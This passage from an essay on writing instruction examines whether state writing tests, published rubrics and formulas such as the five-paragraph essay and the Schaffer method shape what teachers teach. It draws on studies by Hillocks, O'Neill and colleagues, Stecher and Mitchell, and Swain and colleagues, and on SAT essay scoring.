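Students wrote more, and more teachers gave them readers other than an examiner, so this does not look like simple decline. But teachers also described pressure toward formulas. A 12th-grade English teacher said students had to include certain things and a set number of quotations, and added, "I think our essays become the same thing." A history assignment from the later study improved on the Reformation question by giving tenth graders documents on the French Revolution, but then asked them to discuss three causes. Applebee notes that this request nudges students toward a variation on the five-paragraph theme.

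Neither side says much about how the increase in writing complicates the argument. If students in 1980 hardly wrote anything longer than a paragraph, they can't have written many five-paragraph essays. Tests that led schools to assign more essays could have increased the number of formulaic ones, even if their share of all essays stayed the same. A critic could say the tests spread the formula, and a defender could reply that students would otherwise have been doing worksheets.

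Applebee attributes much of the present pattern to high-stakes exams, but his figures can't show how far the exams spread the formula. Neither study counted the teachers who taught it, and the second was not designed to replicate the first. Much else changed over those 30 years, including the research on how to teach writing. The exams also required little writing. Open-ended answers of any length made up only 17 percent of the grade on English tests in middle school and 29 percent in high school.

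Better evidence would come from tracking the same measure of teaching in several states that adopted tests at different times. Suppose 40 percent of English teachers in two neighboring states taught the five-paragraph outline in 1980. One state then introduced an essay test, and by 1995 the figure was 70 percent in that state and 50 percent in the other. Causes that predate the test would explain the original 40 percent, and whatever affected both states would explain a rise of 10 points. The test could account for the other 20 points, provided the state that adopted it hadn't also made some other relevant change, such as increasing class sizes. Without such records, researchers have mostly had to compare states with different kinds of test after the fact.

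Dropping a test would also provide some evidence of its influence. If teachers gave up the formula within a year or two, the test had probably kept them teaching it. If they went on teaching it, the test could still have done harm, because teachers like Leigh pass on what worked for them at school. Students who learned the formula for a state exam in 1995 could still be teaching it in 2025, long after the state dropped the exam.

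## The case for teaching a formula and publishing the criteria

Some teachers keep the five-paragraph essay out of habit, and others because they have seen it help students who could hardly organize a page. According to Vieregge's *The Five Paragraph Essay is Rhetorically Sound*, the form has few vocal defenders in college English departments. Its defenders mostly argue on behalf of beginners. Published scoring criteria have their own defenders, who may not like the five-paragraph essay. A few testing specialists have gone further and argued that schools should want teachers to teach to the test, provided the test is good enough.

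### One thing at a time

A student writing an essay has to find something to say, put it in order, build sentences and spell the words, all more or less at once. The formula provides the order, so a beginner who knows where the thesis goes, and that each of the next three paragraphs opens with a reason, can concentrate on the reasons. Teachers call this kind of temporary support a scaffold, and they expect students to drop it once ordering ideas becomes easier.

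Nunnally (1991), in *Breaking the Five-Paragraph-Theme Barrier*, compared the form to a junior tennis racket, a student flute and a bicycle with training wheels. He wrote that nothing is wrong with any of them as long as people understand what they are for. In a passage quoted by Education Week (2012), he added that students can learn to write a thesis statement before they have to write a whole essay, and that teachers can check each part separately. Byung-In Seo (2007) made a similar comparison with building houses, which all need a foundation, walls and a roof before anyone adds individual touches.

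Kerri Smith, who taught first-year composition at Fairleigh Dickinson University, wrote in 2006 that students who knew the five-paragraph form intimately were almost always "more prepared to take on the challenge of college-level writing". Emma Nichols, a high school English teacher who cites both Smith and Seo, turned to the form in her first year of teaching, after her 10th graders handed in incoherent memoirs. Mark Anderson, a New York teacher, told Sawchuk that a looser workshop approach at his previous school tended to fail students with disabilities and those with weak spelling and grammar. He said the five-paragraph form at least got them to state their ideas clearly.

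These are teachers' impressions, and Smith's is hard to interpret. Students who arrive at college knowing the form well may also have gone to more orderly schools or paid more attention, so they might have been better prepared whatever their teachers had taught them.

### The Schaffer method

Jane Schaffer, a teacher in San Diego, devised a much stricter formula and began publishing it in 1995. Her nine-week course teaches a four-paragraph essay. Wiley (2000), in *The Popularity of Formulaic Writing (and Why We Need to Resist)*, describes how it builds each body paragraph:

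1. A topic sentence states the point.
2. A concrete detail follows, such as a fact, an example, a quotation or an event from the plot.
3. Two sentences of commentary give the writer's interpretation or reaction.
4. A second concrete detail follows, with two more sentences of commentary.
5. A concluding sentence ends the paragraph.

That makes eight sentences, which must come to at least 100 words. The introduction needs at least three sentences, 40 words and a thesis. The conclusion also needs 40 words, all of them commentary. The student who wrote earlier about a brother's night job might turn that material into this paragraph:

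| Part | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Topic sentence | My brother's job at the supermarket cost him more than he earned from it. |
| Concrete detail | He stocked shelves until eleven on school nights and failed chemistry. |
| Commentary | Chemistry is hard to follow on five hours of sleep, because each lesson depends on the one before. |
| Commentary | I think he would have passed if his manager had sent him home at nine. |
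| Concrete detail | He had to give up the job in July to repeat the course in summer school. |
| Commentary | The late shifts therefore cost him the months when he could have worked full time. |
| Commentary | Shorter hours in the winter would have left him with more money by September. |
| Concluding sentence | A student should not take a job that ends at eleven. |

The format helps somewhat here, because it made the student find a second fact and explain why both matter, which is more than the Texas samples did. But the new version leaves out the angry customers. In the first version, the brother also learned something from the job, and the student had to weigh that against the failed course. This topic sentence leaves no room for that. Wiley's complaint that formulas force "premature closure" on complicated questions describes the loss fairly well.

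Schaffer took her ratio of commentary to detail from graded essays. She reported counting words in hundreds of them over a decade and finding that those with high grades had at least twice as much commentary as detail. This is a very direct form of rubric-driven instruction, since she based the lessons on what graders liked. The inference is risky because students with a lot to say about a book will comment more, so making other students write two comments per fact may reproduce the proportion without the ideas.

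Several high school teachers who used the method told Wiley that their struggling students improved rapidly. Grading also got faster, because teachers could look for the required parts and refer students to Schaffer's rubric. Some students found the method boring.

### Taking the scaffold down

Schaffer wanted students to stay with the pattern until they had mastered it, after which they could leave it. She wrote that some left early, while others kept it because it helped them face a blank page. Wiley objects that her course doesn't teach students how to move beyond the pattern. The teachers he interviewed thought the method belonged in 9th and 10th grade and that students should move on by 11th, but they didn't know what to teach next. One student was so pleased with his results that he asked whether he could use the formula for everything he wrote.

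Wiley uses a distinction from James Collins, who studied struggling writers, to explain why students get stuck. Students need to know what a paragraph looks like, how to produce one, and when a given kind is suitable. Schaffer's course mostly teaches the first. A student who has learned only that has no reason to stop writing eight-sentence paragraphs when the assignment changes. The training-wheels comparison has the same weakness, because training wheels let a child ride without learning to balance.

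Kimberly Wesley's *The Ill Effects of the Five Paragraph Theme* (2000) adds that the form tends to stunt critical thinking. In a passage quoted on the blog mrjoeferro (2015), she describes it as the only kind of writing considered good and the only kind that would earn an A. Where that is true, a student who drops the formula risks a lower grade. Nichols saw something similar later in her career, when her sophomores' papers on the Vietnam War scored fairly high despite their mechanical thesis statements and obvious quotations. She concluded that she had set them up for it.

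Many defenders concede most of this. An article from the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2021) describes the form as a possible starting point for new writers and attributes the problems to teaching it as the only option. Melissa Mazzaferro, a middle school teacher whom Sawchuk interviewed, taught the form as a start but let students make as many points as they needed. When she helped older students with college application essays, she made them throw out any that had five paragraphs. Nunnally suggested asking students which ideas support their thesis, without asking for three.

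This reply depends on what later teachers do. A teacher with 150 students who can already write a tidy essay may not rush to change how they write, especially if tidy essays will also score well on the next test. So the scaffold argument may be right about beginners but still be a poor description of what happens to most students who learn the form.

Graff and Birkenstein (2008), in *In Teaching Composition, 'Formulaic' Is Not a Four-Letter Word*, think students should keep using formulas. They consider the five-paragraph essay a weak one because it lets writers argue as if nobody had disagreed with them. They would replace it with sentence patterns that bring in other people's views. In one pattern, the writer grants that something is true and then says what they still maintain. A writer could use it to bring back the angry customers: "While it's true that my brother learned to calm down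 angry customers, I still maintain that he should have gone home at nine."

Graff and Birkenstein answer Wiley directly. They write that teachers urge students to explore and complicate their ideas, but students often don't know how, and they can learn how from a pattern. I think this is the best answer to the charge of premature closure, although a student can still fill in the blank with an objection that nobody would make.

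A post on Inframethodology, a blog about academic writing, defends the five-paragraph essay in its original form. It responds to Brian Sztabnik, who had pointed out that none of that year's most popular posts on Edutopia, an education website, had five paragraphs. The post is itself a five-paragraph essay, and it argues that the form need not stifle creativity. But a practiced writer who chooses the form for a reason is in a different position from a 10th grader who knows no other.

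### Telling every student what counts

Teachers have standards even when they don't write them down. A student could not have used the grades from one of Diederich's readers to guess what the next reader would want. Students whose parents read their drafts, or who have read many essays themselves, are likely to be better at guessing a teacher's standards. Publishing the criteria lets every student know at least some of what the teacher wants.

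Schaffer wanted her method to make writing "accessible to everyone," and Graff and Birkenstein think formulas can be democratizing for the same reason. ASCD's *Seven Practices for Effective Learning* describes a high school teacher who starts a research unit by handing out the rubric and anonymous papers of varying quality from earlier years. Students use both while they work. Separate scores for each criterion also help, because a student who gets only an overall 2 may not know whether to work on evidence or spelling. A post from Authentic Education recommends scoring distinct criteria separately and describes holistic scoring as sacrificing effectiveness for speed.

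Wiley doubts that a formula helps the students it is meant for as much as this suggests. Schaffer's format requires every student to write commentary, and Schaffer observed that students resist this because they are not used to saying what they think. Students who have grown up giving their opinions at home will find it easier. Wiley therefore thinks the students who always do well will do well again, because the formula supplies the part of the essay they would have managed anyway.

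Brannon, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *The Five-Paragraph Essay and the Deficit Model of Education*, reply to Smith and Seo more harshly. They object to teachers treating students as disorganized and having them fit their thoughts into "prefabricated formats". ASCD's *Beyond the Five Paragraph Essay* quotes them comparing such writing to working-class jobs that call for following orders and little individual thought. It would be seriously unfair if schools gave the formula to poorer students and discussion to richer ones. Wiley makes a similar point about remedial classes, where students get workbook drills year after year.

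Defenders can answer that keeping the criteria secret would not give those students any more discussion. A school can also publish criteria without teaching a formula. A rubric can require students to support each reason with facts that a reader can check, and let them decide how many paragraphs to write. The fairness argument is much stronger for a rubric like that than for Schaffer's, which has students count words and sentences.

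### Tests worth teaching to

Measurement-driven instruction is teaching whose content depends on a test because the test has serious consequences for teachers or students. In 1987 W. James Popham, a testing specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended it as the most cost-effective way to improve public education, though critics use the idea as an accusation. If teachers were going to follow the test, officials could improve teaching by improving the test. *Should Instruction Be Measurement Driven?*, a conference paper debating his proposal, notes that he specified several features a good program should have.

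In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), Popham called the vast majority of rubrics "instructionally fraudulent". Some had criteria that applied to a single task, such as interpreting a picture of a vacuum bottle, and so were no help with other tasks. Others were so general that they barely explained what makes work good. Indiana's call for essays that explore "many facets of the topic" is nearly as general. Others were too long for teachers to use.

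He wanted three to five criteria, each of which a teacher can teach and a student can apply to many tasks. If he had to choose between getting scorers to agree and improving instruction, he would choose instruction. State testing programs have strong reasons to choose agreement, because so much depends on the scores.

Wiggins (1990), in *The Case for Authentic Assessment*, wanted to change the task as well as the rubric. He proposed testing students on work worth doing for its own sake, such as researching a question or revising a paper thoroughly. Students could then prepare openly, as musicians rehearse for a recital. Wiggins argued in *Assessing Student Performance* (1993) that assessment should improve performance as well as audit it, and he criticized the secrecy of ordinary tests.

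Whether practice spoils a test depends on what the test is for. Messick describes a musician whose sight-reading exercise turned out to be a familiar piece. Having practiced the piece spoils a test of sight-reading, but not a recital. A timed essay on an unseen prompt is like sight-reading, whereas Wiggins wanted something closer to a recital. Wiggins estimated that having human judges score such tasks cost about $2 per student, compared with one cent for a multiple-choice test, and suggested testing only a sample of students if that was too expensive.

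On this view, narrowing is the fault of a particular test or rubric, and a better one would widen teaching again. The gains at Maine West under Hillocks's scoring guide are encouraging, but they came from one school's own program, and Popham's proposal depends on tests with serious consequences. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* doubts that better high-stakes tests will succeed where earlier ones disappointed. It cites Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to distort both the number and the work it is meant to measure. In a well-known case from multiple-choice testing, reported in *Educational Leadership* (1992), almost every state claimed to be above the national average, and the researcher Lorrie Shepard attributed this largely to teaching to the test.

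Popham later conceded much of the damage. In *Educational Mismeasurement* (2000), he wrote that pressure for scores had driven some teachers to drop whatever the test left out and to drill students until the students lost their love of learning. He included himself among the measurement specialists who should have foreseen this. He still thought properly constructed high-stakes tests could help, but said the programs then in use needed a dramatic overhaul or should be scrapped. His main target was standardized achievement tests, so the criticism applies less directly to essays. Even so, his theory is hard to refute if every bad result can be blamed on a bad test. To test it fairly, researchers would have to identify the good tests before looking at how they affect teaching.

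### Where the formula does not fit

Popham also warned in 1997 against confusing a test with the skill behind it, because students drilled on one task may stumble on another that calls for the same skill. Defenders of the formula therefore have a demanding standard to meet. If the formula is a scaffold, students who learned it should write better than similar students who spent the same time on something else. They should also do better on tasks that need a different structure, such as the book review and work memo that Catherine Snow mentioned to Sawchuk, and rely less on the outline as they improve. If Wiley is right, students will do better on essays like the ones they practiced but write their college application essays in the same mechanical way.

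The fairness argument also requires that students who get little help with writing at home gain the most, including on assignments where they have to supply their own ideas. Steve Graham told Sawchuk that surprisingly little research compares the five-paragraph essay with other ways of teaching writing, so the closest evidence comes from trials that taught structure and writing strategies more generally.

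## Did the form of the test change what teachers taught?

To see whether teaching varied with the form of the test, Hillocks picked five states whose tests differed in format and in how much depended on the scores. He and his assistants interviewed more than 350 teachers, administrators and state officials. In each state they covered two urban districts, two suburban ones, a small town and a rural district (Hillocks, 2006, *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003*).

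| State | What students did | Share who described teaching a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Wrote for 40 minutes from a prompt without information | 72% |
| Texas | Wrote for up to a school day from a prompt without information | Nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | Collected a portfolio over a year or more | 6% |
| New York | Wrote four essays, three of them about texts in the exam | 5% |

The formula was mostly the five-paragraph essay. Hillocks's 2003 article gives no figure for Oregon, where students got a bare prompt but wrote over three days. A low figure there would have suggested that extra days can make up for missing facts, since students can look things up. Hillocks seems to have thought so. Manzo reported in *Schools Stress Writing for the Test* (2001) that Hillocks considered Oregon's test, like New York's, more thoughtful than those of Illinois and Texas.

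Chance can't explain the gap between the first two states and the last two. With about 60 teachers in each state, 6 percent is about four people, and 72 percent is more than 40. The gap between Illinois and Texas is much less certain. Administrators told Hillocks that formulaic writing had become policy across whole districts, so teachers in the same district were probably giving much the same answer. One district in six is about 17 percent of a state's sample, which equals the 17-point difference between the two states, so a single district with a strict policy could account for the gap. The interviews therefore suggest that teachers will adopt a formula even when the stakes are low, but they don't show that low stakes encourage formulas.

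Reviewers disagreed about how well Hillocks reported the study in *The Testing Trap* (2002). *Testing the Tests* calls the book "meticulously crafted". In Shiken's *Book Review* (2006), written for language testers, Tim Newfields complained that the book gave percentages without sample sizes and almost no information about how Hillocks collected the data. Hillocks's articles supply some of these details, although the reported totals don't quite agree. The publisher mentions over 300 interviews and the 2003 article more than 350, while Hillocks's 2006 review gives over 60 teachers and over 20 administrators per state, which would make more than 400.

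A more important limitation is that these figures record what people said in interviews. Kentucky's teachers knew their state wanted variety, so one who taught an outline for the persuasive piece might not have mentioned it. Illinois teachers had less reason to keep quiet. But even if only half of the Kentucky teachers who used a formula admitted it, the true share would be 12 percent, still far below the share in Texas.

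### Low stakes in Illinois

Illinois worked hard to show teachers how it scored essays, which may help explain why they taught to the test when little depended on it. Chapman (1990), in *Authentic Writing Assessment*, described the program from inside the state's education department. Scorers judged focus, support, organization and conventions, as Florida's did, but rated each separately. They also rated "integration," or how well the whole essay did what the assignment required. The state added the ratings together, and none of the criteria called for five paragraphs.

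The state ran workshops in which teachers learned the criteria one at a time and practiced scoring sample papers. Other teachers led the sessions and explained how they had adapted the system for their own classes. More than 1,000 teachers took the training in the program's first five years. Trainers reported great enthusiasm, especially among elementary teachers, most of whom had never learned anything about teaching writing beyond grammar, spelling and penmanship. Chapman wanted teachers to adapt their methods to prepare students for the test, and had published an article the year before called "Teaching to the writing test is O.K."

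Teachers with no other training might well have relied on this rubric even if nobody checked the scores. But Chapman doesn't report what teachers did after the workshops, so the connection with the 72 percent is only a guess.

Hillocks found some evidence in all five states he studied that the form of the test changed what teachers taught. Few teachers had advanced training in writing, and the vast majority used sample papers from the scoring guides in their lessons. Most of those who gave an opinion approved of their state's test. In Texas, 61 percent thought the test supported a desirable writing program and 24 percent thought it did not (Hillocks, 2006). Many of these teachers evidently did not feel the state was forcing them to teach badly.

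Discussing a rubric can also lead teachers away from the formula. Rethinking Schools' *Reclaiming Assessment* describes a scoring session at which one teacher, apparently following a rule she had brought with her, gave the lowest score on every trait to any essay that did not have five paragraphs. Her colleagues questioned this, and the group went back to the rubric and the model papers.

### Three states with three kinds of test

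*What Teachers Say About Different Kinds of Mandated State Writing Tests* (O'Neill, Murphy and colleagues, 2005) compared three states without relying on the five-paragraph essay. California's writing test was multiple choice and required no writing. Georgia gave high school juniors 90 minutes to write a persuasive essay, which they had to pass to graduate. Kentucky's high school portfolio had seven pieces, including a letter to the reviewer, personal and literary writing, and two expository pieces. The state rewarded or penalized schools, but not students, for the results.

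In spring 2001 the researchers wrote to high schools that sent students to one state university in each state. They asked each principal to choose an English teacher at random to fill in a questionnaire. Teachers returned 419 of 770 questionnaires in California (54 percent), 129 of 434 in Georgia (30 percent) and 63 of 196 in Kentucky (32 percent).

| Teachers who said that | California | Georgia | Kentucky |
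|---|---|---|---|
| The state test strongly influenced their teaching | 15% | 46% | 76% |
| They assigned responses to literature more often than anything else | 72% | 50% | 52% |
| They assigned persuasive essays more than once a year | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| They assigned papers of 450 words some or most of the time | 63% | 44% | 58% |
| They usually required only one draft | 29% | 39% | 26% |
| They usually allowed three or more days | 71% | 27% | 54% |
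| They had attended training in teaching writing in the past year | 72% | 53% | 82% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one in drafts.

Georgia's teachers assigned more of the kind of writing that was on the test, often under similar conditions. Nearly a quarter collected the finished paper on the day they assigned it, against 8 percent in California and 13 percent in Kentucky. In written comments, one teacher complained that the school stressed the five-paragraph essay so much that it ignored practically every other form. Another was pleased that, because of the test, everyone now got writing instruction. Before it, students who weren't preparing for college had taken multiple-choice and true-false tests while the others wrote essays.

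Kentucky's portfolio had the strongest influence of the three tests, yet the state's teachers did not assign the narrowest range of writing. The short story was the most frequent assignment for 18 percent of them, compared with 1 percent in California and none in Georgia. Teachers who report a strong influence from a test have therefore not necessarily narrowed the range of writing they assign.

The figures also suggest that many of Kentucky's teachers taught to the requirements, assigning one short story for the portfolio and then stopping. The portfolio required a literary piece, which could be a short story, a poem or a play. Sixty-three percent of teachers assigned a short story exactly once that year, and none assigned four or more. Only 16 percent assigned more than one, compared with 23 percent in each of the other states. Kentucky students were more likely to write at least one story,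 because the state's requirements covered more kinds of writing than Georgia's did.

California makes it harder to rank the tests. Its teachers had no state rubric or writing test to follow, but they gave students the most time and assigned 450-word papers at least as often as Kentucky's did. However, they concentrated on writing about literature, which O'Neill and colleagues think is what English teachers assign by default. Georgia's teachers assigned as much variety of writing as Kentucky's, and their teaching looks narrow mainly in its short papers and short deadlines.

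Training could explain some of this. Kentucky paid for regional writing consultants, summer institutes and televised courses as part of the reform that created the portfolio. The National Writing Project, a network that trains writing teachers, began in California in 1974 and had 16 sites there. Many of its Georgia sites opened only in the mid-to-late 1990s. Teachers trained to have students draft and revise will probably allow several days for a paper whatever the state test looks like. So training explains Georgia's short deadlines about as well as the test does, and may also explain part of Kentucky's 6 percent in Hillocks's interviews. It is a much weaker explanation for why Georgia's teachers were more likely to assign persuasive essays repeatedly.

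The low return rates in Georgia and Kentucky are another reason for caution, because teachers with strong feelings about the test may have been more likely to reply. The comments also don't help much in judging how Kentucky teachers felt, since 19 of the 39 are negative according to the article's text but only four are according to its table. O'Neill and colleagues don't report how many teachers taught the five-paragraph essay, so their survey is better evidence for the broader claim that test form affects assignments than for the claim about the formula.

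### Rubric-driven instruction in Vermont

The most detailed evidence on how a rubric affects lessons comes from mathematics. Vermont's fourth graders saved their mathematics work during the year and submitted five to seven of their best pieces. Scorers rated each piece on seven criteria, four about solving the problem and three about communicating the solution. For *Portfolio-Driven Reform* (1995), Stecher and Mitchell surveyed and interviewed 20 teachers from a random sample of schools across the range of test scores.

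The teachers named more than 20 problem-solving skills that they taught. These were the seven most common:

| Skill | Teachers who named it |
|---|---|
| Making a table or organized list | 60% |
| Representing or communicating the work to others | 55% |
| Reading and understanding the problem | 55% |
| Making a picture or diagram | 50% |
| Looking for other approaches | 50% |
| Relating the problem to the real world | 40% |
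| Picking out the important information | 35% |

All seven appeared in the scoring rubric. Two standard ways of solving a problem, working backward and guess-and-check, came lower on the list.

The rubric also affected which problems students saw. Three quarters of the teachers said they didn't assign a task unless it was likely to address most or all of the seven criteria. This ruled out problems like one that Stecher and Mitchell showed them, in which a child has $1.50 and wants to buy stickers for 79 cents and two paintbrushes at 29 cents each. Students can solve it by adding the prices, with nothing to graph and no pattern to find. One teacher said no student could score above 2 out of 4 on any criterion with this problem.

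Few people would regret losing that problem, but teachers also had to compare two better ones. In one, students found the average high and low temperatures of a city over ten days. In the other, they threw a pair of dice 100 times, tallied the sums and wrote about the pattern. Fifteen of the 20 teachers thought the dice task would lead to higher scores, but only nine thought it was the better lesson. At least six teachers, then, expected the dice task to bring higher scores without considering it the better lesson. If they chose tasks by expected score, they would be giving up a lesson they considered as good or better.

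A teacher told Stecher and Mitchell, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." They called this "rubric-driven instruction" and saw benefits in it too. Problem solving had not been prominent in Vermont's mathematics lessons before the portfolios, and 85 percent of the teachers said the portfolios had led them to add specific problem-solving skills. The portfolios thus broadened mathematics teaching, though the rubric seems to have limited the kind of problem solving that teachers added.

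The researchers thought teachers relied on the rubric because many did not understand problem solving well. Forty percent struggled to define it, and the teachers tended to say more about how a task would score than about what it would teach. High stakes were still only a prospect, so Vermont looks rather like Illinois, with a detailed rubric reaching teachers who had little else to guide them. However, teachers who had attended more training sessions did not answer noticeably differently. The study had only 20 teachers, all of whom had attended at least one session that year, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of training.

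It is uncertain how far this applies to writing. An English teacher has usually written many essays and has some idea of what makes a good one, while a fourth-grade teacher in 1994 may never have done the kind of mathematics that Vermont wanted, and so would need the rubric more. But an English teacher who thinks an essay should have five paragraphs may find little in a rubric like Illinois's to change that view.

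### When the test changes

Comparisons between states can't separate the effect of the test from the states' other differences, but when one state changes its test, most of its teachers and schools stay the same. O'Neill and colleagues describe a 2003 study by their co-author Murphy of a switch from an essay test to a multiple-choice test. After the switch, teachers spent less time on writing and more on grammar and usage, and their comments on students' work also shifted toward grammar. In a 1991 study that O'Neill and colleagues also cite, Smith found a similar change within a single year. Teachers replaced drafting and revision with worksheets on punctuation and capitalization as their district's test approached.

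California made the opposite change in 2001, replacing a multiple-choice test with a writing test. Manzo visited an elementary school in San Diego where students had been writing letters, poems, stories and journals. Nearly all its usually high-achieving students failed to reach proficiency on the new test. The school's reading specialist, Cynthia Marten, said teachers were scrambling to prepare students for the three kinds of writing that might appear on it. She expected them to teach those three pretty well, but for the test rather than for communication.

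Other schools had less writing instruction for a test to narrow. Lucy McCormack Calkins, who directed a reading and writing program at Teachers College, Columbia University, told Manzo that before states tested writing, some teachers taught it well and many didn't teach it. Sally Hampton of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching thought the new tests had led many teachers to introduce more kinds of writing, but she said that in the worst classrooms students practiced only the kinds on the test. The same essay test could therefore widen teaching in a school that had relied on grammar worksheets and narrow it in the school in San Diego, and an average for the whole state might show no change.

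Applebee and colleagues found signs of the same pressure in their 2009–10 national study. A California high school teacher said that the state's new exit exam had brought timed writing into tenth grade, a year earlier than before. In the national survey, 86 percent of middle school teachers and 66 percent of high school teachers considered the state exam important in shaping what they taught.

In the same survey, 55 percent of English teachers said they frequently had students practice timed writing, compared with 24 percent in history and social science, 17 percent in science and 12 percent in mathematics. The critics would expect this difference, because English exams were more likely to include a timed essay. But it is weak evidence, because English teachers assign more writing of every kind.

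In the interviews, an eighth-grade science teacher described telling students to answer in bullet points because the state's scorers did not check sentences and answering every question mattered more than answering well. A history teacher had given up research projects to prepare for tests. But in New York, after a change to the state mathematics exam, students had to explain their reasoning in writing, and a geometry teacher said writing had become quite significant in the course. All three teachers were adjusting to what earned credit, but only the geometry teacher's students wrote more as a result.

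A formula may persist after a school stops requiring it. One high school English department in the study dropped the Schaffer method because students were writing essays that were almost "fill in the blank", but four years later some teachers still used parts of it.

### A design that would settle it

Both Hillocks and O'Neill's team asked teachers about their work after the tests were in place, and neither had a record of what the same teachers did before. A state planning a new writing test could get much better evidence by using a lottery.

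Suppose 80 districts are split evenly into four groups. Half the districts get a bare prompt, and the other half get the same prompt with several pages of facts and opinions about the subject. The time limit, rubric and consequences are the same for everyone. Within each half, teachers in 20 districts also get a week of training. Researchers collect every writing assignment from a random sample of teachers, starting the year before the test. Readers who don't know which group a district is in flag each assignment that fixes the number of paragraphs or the order of the parts. This would identify teachers who use an outline but don't mention it in interviews.

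The share of assignments with a fixed structure might come out like this:

| Group | Year before the test | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt, no training | 40% | 60% |
| Bare prompt, training | 40% | 50% |
| Prompt with readings, no training | 40% | 45% |
| Prompt with readings, training | 40% | 40% |

In these invented numbers, the bare prompt raises the use of fixed structures by 15 points when teachers get no training and by 10 points when they do. Training reduces the use of fixed structures under both kinds of prompt, but more under the bare one, where teachers would otherwise rely on the formula most. If the older causes explained everything, all four groups would use fixed structures about equally often.

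The third group's rise from 40 to 45 percent could still come either from having any writing test at all or from something else that changed across the state. Another 20 districts without the test would help separate these explanations. A portfolio group would also be useful, but portfolios change the time, the subjects and the chance to revise, so a difference there would not show which of these mattered. Researchers should also collect assignments from grades that don't take the test, because any change there would show that the formula was spreading beyond test preparation.

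The hardest part might be persuading the state to keep the test unchanged for three years. O'Neill and colleagues found that all three states they studied were changing their testing systems around the time of the study. Kentucky had revised its system in 1998, California was trying out a new exit exam, and Georgia was planning to overhaul its graduation test soon.

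## Do scorers reward the formula?

Teachers who taught an outline for the test usually assumed that scorers wanted it. Some had studied the scored essays that the state sent back, looking for "the rubric underneath the rubric". Swain, Graves and Morse (2011) report in *A prominent feature analysis of seventh-grade writing* that some of these teachers decided the five-paragraph theme was the key. Others told students never to use the word "you", because they knew the rubric penalized shifts in point of view and thought "you" counted as one. But Swain and colleagues found "you" in several essays with the top score.

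Teachers could be just as wrong about the outline and still teach it. In 2005 the College Board added an essay to the SAT, its college admissions test. Randy Bomer, then president of the National Council of Teachers of English, told Education Week (2005) that people would come to believe, "rightly or wrongly," that one formula earned the top score, and would spend most of their lessons on it.

A teacher might teach the formula because they believe that a formulaic essay is good enough to pass, that only a formulaic essay can get the top score, or that the formula earns extra points for writing that is otherwise no better. The complaint that scoring is biased toward the formula depends on the third belief being true.

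### Enough to pass

The Texas letter that Hillocks analyzed passed with almost no support for its reasons, so a neatly organized letter of unsupported opinions would probably have passed there too.

The SAT essay had no pass mark. Students wrote for 25 minutes, and the College Board added together two readers' scores, each from 1 to 6. The scoring rules made an outline easier to fill. Winerip (2005), in *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors*, quotes a guide that told scorers to overlook factual mistakes, such as dating the American Revolution to 1842. One sample essay with a perfect 6 dated the start of the Civil War at Fort Sumter to late 1862, more than a year late. College Board officials told Winerip that anxious students write badly and that officials didn't want students to get stuck on a date they couldn't remember.

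A student who had no example for a third reason could therefore make one up. Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained on Connecticut Public (2005) that the test encouraged students to put in plenty of details even when these didn't fit the argument. He later coached an 18-year-old for the test. The student's essay, full of historical errors and sloppy reasoning, scored a 5, one point below the top, according to WORLD's *Writes of passage*. Inside Higher Ed reported that Perelman also recommended words he thought the College Board liked, especially "plethora." The student's score shows that an essay could do well despite false content. But a single coached student is weak evidence that scorers rewarded the outline, because the student might have written just as fluently without it, and the coaching covered vocabulary too.

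Students still needed ideas to fill the outline. Swain and colleagues studied 464 essays that seventh graders at three schools in the southeastern United States wrote for a state test in 2004, apparently on the activities they enjoyed outside school. One reader scored each essay from 1 to 4. Of the essays that got a 2, 69 percent kept repeating the same idea, compared with 25 percent of those that got a 4. So a student who made one point in three paragraphs would probably not have scored very well. But only four students got a 1, so almost any essay on the topic earned at least a 2, with or without a formula.

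### Needed for the top score

To find out what went with high scores, Swain and colleagues assembled a team of 12 experienced English teachers, themselves included. The team read the essays without a rubric and noted whatever stood out in each one. They listed 32 features, 22 good and 10 bad. They counted a single striking metaphor but not a single misspelled word.

The researchers gave each essay a point for every good feature and subtracted one for every bad feature. These totals had a correlation of 0.54 with the state's scores, so they accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in them. Some of the remaining variation may be chance, since only one person scored each essay. The state also gave 92 percent of the essays a 2 or a 3, and correlations tend to be lower when most scores are similar.

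These are the shares of essays in which some of the features stood out:

| Feature | Essays scoring 2 | Essays scoring 3 | Essays scoring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective organization | 14% | 30% | 75% |
| Elaborated details | 15% | 37% | 68% |
| Striking words | 9% | 18% | 50% |
| Transitions | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Voice | 17% | 38% | 43% |

The teachers who thought organization mattered were right, at least about the top score. But even standout organization was not required, since a quarter of the essays that got a 4 lacked it.

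Voice, which the researchers defined as an original, personal or authentic view of the subject, did much less to distinguish a 4 from a 3. They also used regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the score when the others stay the same. They removed features that added nothing reliable, including voice, until ten were left. Of these, effective organization raised the predicted score by 0.20 points and elaborated details by 0.28, while weak organization lowered it by 0.22. Scorers may still have valued voice. Essays with voice also tended to have vivid details, metaphors and good organization, so voice added little to the prediction once the regression had counted those features.

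The five-paragraph form was not one of the 32 features. "Effective organization" meant a clear pattern of any kind, which could include the formula. In the example that Swain and colleagues print, the student opens by naming swimming and horse riding, describes each in turn, and ends by naming both again. That is much the same plan as a five-paragraph essay, with two points instead of three. But the student also described the warm breeze and the wet grass, and a reader can't tell from the score whether the plan or these details counted for more. Both school districts had given their teachers extensive training in writing, and the students chose topics and revised drafts in class, so they may have written fewer formulaic essays than students elsewhere.

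In August 2006, the College Board (2006) announced that only 8 percent of SAT essays had the typical five-paragraph structure, based on a random sample of 6,498 essays written between March 2005 and January 2006. People have used the figure as evidence that students don't often write this way. The announcement doesn't show how well five-paragraph essays scored, because it gives average scores for first-person essays and essays in cursive, but not for the 8 percent.

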